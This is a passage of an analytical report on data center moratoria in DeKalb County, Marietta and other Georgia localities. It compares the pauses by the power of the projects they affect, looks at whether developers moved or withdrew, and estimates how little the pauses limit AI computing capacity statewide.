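The two terms together will last almost 18 months, longer than DeKalb's freeze had lasted when Shadowbox sued. Marietta still faces less legal risk. It has a draft amendment it can take up again, whereas DeKalb's Board had rejected its only draft. Marietta also approved the one application pending when the pause began, and no other company has publicly claimed that city officials promised it a permit. The risk would grow if the council let most of 2027 pass without returning to the amendment.

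### Whether Marietta has the power for a large data center

Tumlin argued that residents had less to fear than they thought, because Marietta cannot supply enough power for the massive data centers used for AI. The mayor said the city's utility cannot support a project of more than 20 MW, and added, "we could never build 250-500 megawatts, that's really off the table."

That limit is just above the 18 MW in Prime's application. It rules out the giant campuses that caused disputes elsewhere in Georgia, but not more projects like the one on Powers Ferry Place, which drew the largest protests in Marietta. Whether the city could serve a second one depends on what Tumlin meant. If 20 MW is the most that Marietta Power can deliver to any single site, several companies could each build a data center up to that size. If 20 MW is the city's total spare capacity, Prime's project would use 90% of it.

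The mayor's 20 MW figure is also hard to reconcile with the city's earlier decisions. In 2025 the council rezoned the Bells Ferry land for a 108 MW campus, more than five times the limit, and the city later discussed supplying up to 60 MW there. The utility may have been counting on new equipment and extra wholesale power that the customer would have paid for under a contract. In that case, 20 MW is the most the city can supply now, and a large customer could raise the limit by paying for more capacity.

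Marietta Power's limit may not keep out every large campus, because some developers might be able to buy electricity from Georgia Power instead. Georgia law generally lets a new customer with a load of at least 900 kilowatts choose its supplier, although exceptions may apply inside a city that runs its own utility.

Tumlin's argument therefore supports a permanent rule better than it supports relying on the grid. A zoning limit of 20 MW per site would have let residents enforce the mayor's assurance, and the city would have lost nothing by adopting it if it truly could not supply more. The reported terms of the November proposal restricted where data centers could go and required a council vote on each, but did not limit their power.

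## How much of Georgia's buildout the pauses touch

DeKalb's freeze has held up at least one very large data center, but Marietta's pause has not stopped any project that the city or a company has named. Both were still in force in early December 2026. Capital B, a nonprofit news organization, reports that DeKalb cannot process new data center applications until March 30, 2027, so the Board renewed its freeze after September 30. The county has also rejected the campus proposed near Ellenwood.

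### The affected projects in megawatts

The clearest case of delay is Shadowbox Studios' site in south DeKalb, for which the company asked Georgia Power for 651 MW. Shadowbox applied to change the use on its land disturbance permit. According to the company's appeal letter, posted by DeKalb County (2026), a county engineering manager replied on June 12, 2026, that the county would not accept or review the application because of the moratorium.

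The freeze's effect on the proposed Ellenwood campus is less clear, because the developer applied before the freeze began. The freeze did affect the timing. DeKalb County's *Application of PCC-DeKalb, LLC* (2026) records that in June 2026 a community council voted to put the case off for two zoning cycles so that the county could first adopt rules and let the moratorium expire. But planning staff recommended denial under the existing code, so the campus would have been at risk of rejection even without the freeze.

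The project tracker Cleanview lists the Ellenwood campus at 1 million square feet and gives no power figure. Other Georgia campuses offer a rough guide:

- Raffetto, in *Digital Realty plans $2B data center campus development near Atlanta*, described a campus at Fort Gillem, less than two miles from the Ellenwood site, with up to 200 MW in 1.9 million square feet. That is 105 MW per million square feet.
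- Project Springbank in Bartow County would use 432 MW in six buildings of 379,000 square feet, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, or 190 MW per million.
- Project West in Troup County would use up to 600 MW in 1.5 million square feet, by figures in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, or 400 MW per million.

At these densities, the Ellenwood campus would need between 105 and 400 MW, with 190 MW as a reasonable middle estimate. These estimates assume that the developer would have built the whole campus and that 1 million square feet counts both floors of each building. If the area was 2 million square feet, as opponents said, the estimates double.

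The table compares each project with the roughly 10,000 MW of new capacity that state regulators approved for Georgia Power in December 2025, and with the 2,882 MW of data centers under construction in metro Atlanta in mid-2026. For example, Prime Storage's 18 MW project in Marietta equals 0.18% of the newly approved capacity (18 ÷ 10,000).

| Project | Power | Share of 10,000 MW | Share of 2,882 MW | Effect of the pause |
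|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowbox, DeKalb | 651 MW | 6.5% | 22.6% | County refused the application |
| Ellenwood campus, DeKalb | About 190 MW (105 to 400) | 1.9% (1.1% to 4%) | 6.6% (3.6% to 13.9%) | Decision delayed, then rejection |
| Second company in south DeKalb | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Blocked, by the company's account |
| Prime Storage, Marietta | 18 MW | 0.18% | 0.6% | Exempt, and approved in August 2026 |
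| Bells Ferry Road, Marietta | 108 MW | 1.1% | 3.7% | Exempt, but stalled without a power contract |

These shares show scale only. Marietta's own utility would supply the two projects there, so they would not draw directly on Georgia Power's 10,000 MW. None of the DeKalb projects had started construction. Shadowbox's 651 MW comes from an application for power, which is much less binding than a contract, so it may belong with the 60,700 MW of large projects that had made no commitment to Georgia Power in March. It is about 1.1% of that total.

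DeKalb's freeze therefore matters far more than Marietta's by this measure, and nearly all of the difference comes from Shadowbox's 651 MW request. If Shadowbox could never have found a tenant or financing for that much capacity, the freeze has delayed much less than the table suggests.

### Other Georgia moratoria

*Georgia Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory, lists 24 data center moratoria through April 2026, in 18 counties and six cities. It counts 14 as in force, but that number is approximate. The inventory omits Rockdale County, where commissioners extended a pause in May, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *New data center applications paused in Rockdale County* (2026). It also marks Roswell's pause as expired, but the pause was still running in June, when staff planned to ask for another extension, according to Hoodline's *Roswell Doubles Down on Data Center Freeze as City Pumps the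 Brakes* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reported that the pause was originally set to end on April 12.

Many of these pauses were preventive. At least seven entries in the inventory identify no particular project. WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026) reported that Cherokee County had no pending applications when it added 180 days to its pause in August. Cobb County extended its pause the same month through its consent agenda, which commissioners use to pass routine business without debate, according to WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026).

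| Place | Start | Length | Scope | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County | July 8, 2025 | 100 days, extended to March 30, 2027 | All new or expanded data centers | Board rejected its draft rules; Shadowbox sued |
| Marietta | July 8, 2026 | To December 31, 2026, then through 2027 | New applications; two projects exempt | Council approved one exempt project and tabled rules |
| Cobb County | February 24, 2026 | 180 days, extended to February 2027 | New applications and permits | Still in force |
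| Clayton County | September 3, 2025 | 120 days, then extended | Land outside cities | Lovejoy, a city in the county, took up a 1,200 MW project |
| Cherokee County | July 2026 | 30 days, then 180 more | New applications | Staff began work on rules |
| Rockdale County | By May 2026 | Extended to September 8, 2026 | Data centers and battery storage | County was rewriting its development code; later status unclear |
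| Roswell | January 12, 2026 | 90 days, then extended | New data centers | Staff sought more time in June |
| Milton | June 15, 2026 | 30 days, with extensions possible | Applications to create or operate a data center | Later status unclear |
| LaGrange | September 23, 2025 | 180 days | New and expanded data centers; one site exempt | Google's partner filed to expand at the exempt site |
| Savannah | Late August 2026 | 155 days, with a limit of 215 | 10 MW or more, and conversions of large industrial buildings | Surrounding Chatham County moved to adopt its own |
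| Coweta County | May 2025 | 180 days | New data centers | Rules, then approval of a 900 MW campus |
| Athens-Clarke County | December 2, 2025 | About four months | New data centers | Rules allowing them in heavy industrial zones |
| Social Circle | September 2025 | 90 days, extended by 90 | New data centers | Rules requiring a special permit |
| Fayetteville | January 29, 2026 | 90 days, replaced after five weeks | Annexations, rezonings, variances and concept plans | Citywide ban |
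| Bulloch County | February 17, 2026 | 90 days, extended to December 31, 2026, then by six months | Any data center permit outside cities | Commissioners rejected a permanent ban |

Milton's dates come from the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026). Direct Message News' *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (2026) reports that Savannah adopted its pause.

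Coweta, Athens-Clarke, Social Circle and Fayetteville each took about seven months or less to adopt rules or a ban. By early December 2026, DeKalb had gone almost 17 months without adopting either. A large, divided county with contested sites may need more time than a small city, but Coweta faced a 900 MW proposal and still finished in 2025.

Savannah's ordinance would not allow such a long pause. The text the city posted allows one extension of up to 60 days, and only if the council finds its study is incomplete and a pause is still necessary. It also lists what the study must cover and preserves the filing dates of applications already submitted. DeKalb's draft resolutions had none of these limits. A developer suing Savannah would find it harder to argue that the city was using a temporary order as a ban.

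Fewer local governments banned data centers than adopted rules for them. Fayetteville prohibited new data centers in every zoning district in March 2026, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta suburb considers, then bans data centers* (2026) reported another suburban ban in October. In Bulloch County, near Savannah, a proposed ban failed 4 to 3 on the chairman's tiebreaking vote, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair's tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). On December 1, the county extended its pause by another six months, according to the paper's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). Like DeKalb, Bulloch had agreed to a pause but not to a permanent policy.

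### Where the large projects are

Most of the biggest projects with published power figures are in places where no pause could stop them. The next table lists eight projects. Together they would need about 8,400 MW, of which Shadowbox would account for just under 8%.

| Project | Power | Local rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Effingham County | 3,200 MW | Allowed by right on heavy industrial land |
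| Stillwater Technology Park, Lovejoy | 1,200 MW | City rezoned the land during the county's pause |
| Switch, Bartow County | 1,200 MW | County welcomes data centers |
| Project Sail, Coweta County | About 900 MW | Approved after the county's pause ended |
| Shadowbox, DeKalb County | 651 MW | Blocked by the freeze |
| Project West, Troup County | Up to 600 MW | County adopted a 90-day pause in September 2025 |
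| Project Springbank, Bartow County | 432 MW | County welcomes data centers |
| Digital Realty, Forest Park | Up to 200 MW | Approved before Clayton County's pause |

A large project can easily fall outside a county's pause, as one did in Lovejoy. The city annexed the roughly 400-acre site in 2024 for housing, then rezoned it in December 2025 to allow data centers, three months after Clayton County stopped taking applications. County commissioners criticized the location, across the street from two schools, but they do not control zoning inside the city. This account comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI's $20B data center dominated Georgia headlines but it wasn't alone* (2026).

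Bulloch County kept its pause on data centers. But Statesboro, the county seat, adopted rules that could allow data centers of up to 50 acres, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens*.

Savannah's pause did not affect the large campus that OpenAI had announced on July 22, 2026, about 30 minutes from downtown. After the announcement, several local governments along the coast reviewed their zoning codes. Savannah's economic development authority told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that large-scale developers had shown no interest in the city itself, though smaller operators had looked at its empty buildings.

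### Whether developers moved, hurried or withdrew

No public record shows a developer leaving DeKalb or Marietta because of a pause and filing for the same project elsewhere. Shadowbox sued, and the Ellenwood developer kept revising its proposal through May 2026. Both companies own their land, so they have much more to lose by moving than a company with only an option to buy.

The pauses may be displacing projects in ways that county applications don't show. A cloud or AI company looking for space can choose a campus in Bartow over one in DeKalb without telling either county. The DeKalb landowner would be left without a tenant, but no application would be withdrawn. This is plausible, but nobody has documented it.

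The closest documented case is in Monroe County, south of Atlanta, where annexation moved the Forsyth Technology Campus from the county's jurisdiction to the city of Forsyth's, according to the inventory *Georgia Moratoria*. The county's pause followed a public backlash against the campus, but the inventory does not establish that the developer sought annexation to escape the pause.

Two developers withdrew. In Fayetteville, Crow Holdings dropped an appeal on March 18, 2026, less than two weeks after the city banned data centers. The planning commission had rejected its proposal two days before the city's pause began, so the ban is a better explanation for the withdrawal than the pause. In Jones County, a developer dropped its plan to rezone more than 600 acres after public opposition. The county later had to rescind its new zoning rules because it had not given proper notice.

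The evidence that developers sped up their applications is even weaker. Coweta's pause ended on November 3, 2025, and its new rules did not come until December 16, so a company could have tried to file under the old code during those six weeks. The inventory shows no such rush. Prime Storage applied in Marietta seven weeks before the city's pause, but its application was part of a national plan it had already announced.

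### Rules for buildings, not for AI

None of the pauses applies only to AI. DeKalb's draft resolutions defined a data center by what the building houses, and Savannah's ordinance uses electrical capacity and floor area. Under either definition, a bank's servers and a cluster of AI chips of the same size count as the same land use.

Some governments do mention AI. Curl's *Garden City imposes data center moratorium* reports that Garden City, near Savannah, included "artificial intelligence processing" in its definition as one example among other kinds of computing. In Warner Robins, residents' concerns about AI helped prompt a six-month pause, according to the Houston Home Journal's *Warner Robins Council approves data center moratorium for six months* (2026). The pause still covers all data centers.

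This makes practical sense because a zoning inspector can measure a wall or read a noise meter, but cannot tell from outside what the servers are computing. The owner can also change what they compute without altering the building, and neighbors hear the same fans regardless. Someone who wants to slow AI in particular would need a different kind of rule, probably from the state or federal government.

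### The effect on AI computing capacity

In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), OpenAI calls computing infrastructure one of the main factors in how quickly AI can improve, so blocking data centers could slow AI. OpenAI was promoting its own project, but few people in the industry would disagree.

A local pause does not necessarily have much effect. By September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had planned nearly 7,000 MW for Stargate, their joint data center program, at sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and elsewhere in the Midwest, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Shadowbox's 651 MW is about 9% of that capacity, and Prime's 18 MW is about 0.25%. OpenAI's Georgia campus is likely larger than all five projects in DeKalb and Marietta combined.

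AI companies can also train models far from their users. OpenAI says it is already training its most advanced models at its campus in Abilene, Texas. A pause near Atlanta could matter more for services that must respond quickly, but a site in the next county would usually work for those too.

Construction figures support the same conclusion. Data center capacity under construction in metro Atlanta grew by about half in the year to mid-2026, and DeKalb's freeze was in force for almost all of that year. This is limited evidence, though, because most of those buildings got their approvals before the pauses spread. Any slowdown from the 2026 pauses would probably show up in construction in 2027 or later.

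Power may limit Atlanta's growth more than land does. If electricity is the limit, as CBRE's Mike Lash said, Georgia Power can sell what Shadowbox does not use to another customer. The freeze would then change which company gets the power, and where, but the state's total would stay about the same.

### Why repeated pauses could still matter

Delay can be very expensive for an individual developer. If Shadowbox has spent the $30 million it is suing for, financing it at an assumed 8% costs $2.4 million a year. Losing its place in line for power could cost far more, because Georgia Power had already committed more than its approved capacity by July 2026. A company that could have signed a contract in 2025 might now wait years longer than the freeze lasts.

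Pauses can also give local governments bargaining power, but in Marietta and Coweta that power came mainly from the developers' need for a rezoning. Prime was exempt from Marietta's pause, yet the city's approval required constant noise monitoring, an independent sound study, and quieter coolers and generators, which Prime's original application had not included. Prime also had to agree not to build data centers at its other Marietta storage sites, East Cobb News reported. Coweta's pause had already ended when the county attached 17 conditions to Project Sail.

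OpenAI promised $80 million in community benefits and a yearly public audit even though it needed no rezoning vote. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, told Axios that companies would win approvals only by "actually doing right by these communities" (*OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*, 2026). This suggests that resistance in one place can improve the terms in another. However, the $80 million is only 0.4% of the project's announced $20 billion cost, and three residents still sued in September over the county zoning change that had allowed such projects, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026).

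The pauses may have their largest effect through state politics. Governor Kemp called data center moratoria "irresponsible," but voters chose a successor who had campaigned for a statewide one. Each local pause shows legislators that the issue has reached another district, including rural and Republican ones. Developers also could not avoid a statewide pause by dealing with a city instead of a county, the route that Lovejoy and Forsyth left open.

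Without state action, the pauses probably do little to limit Georgia's total buildout. Georgia has 159 counties and hundreds of cities, and a developer needs only one that will approve a project. Peter Olsen, Bartow County's administrator, told GPB that he could respect opposition to data centers, but added, "we'll take them." Pauses would start to limit the total only if they covered most of the places with enough land and power for a large campus, which they did not in 2026.
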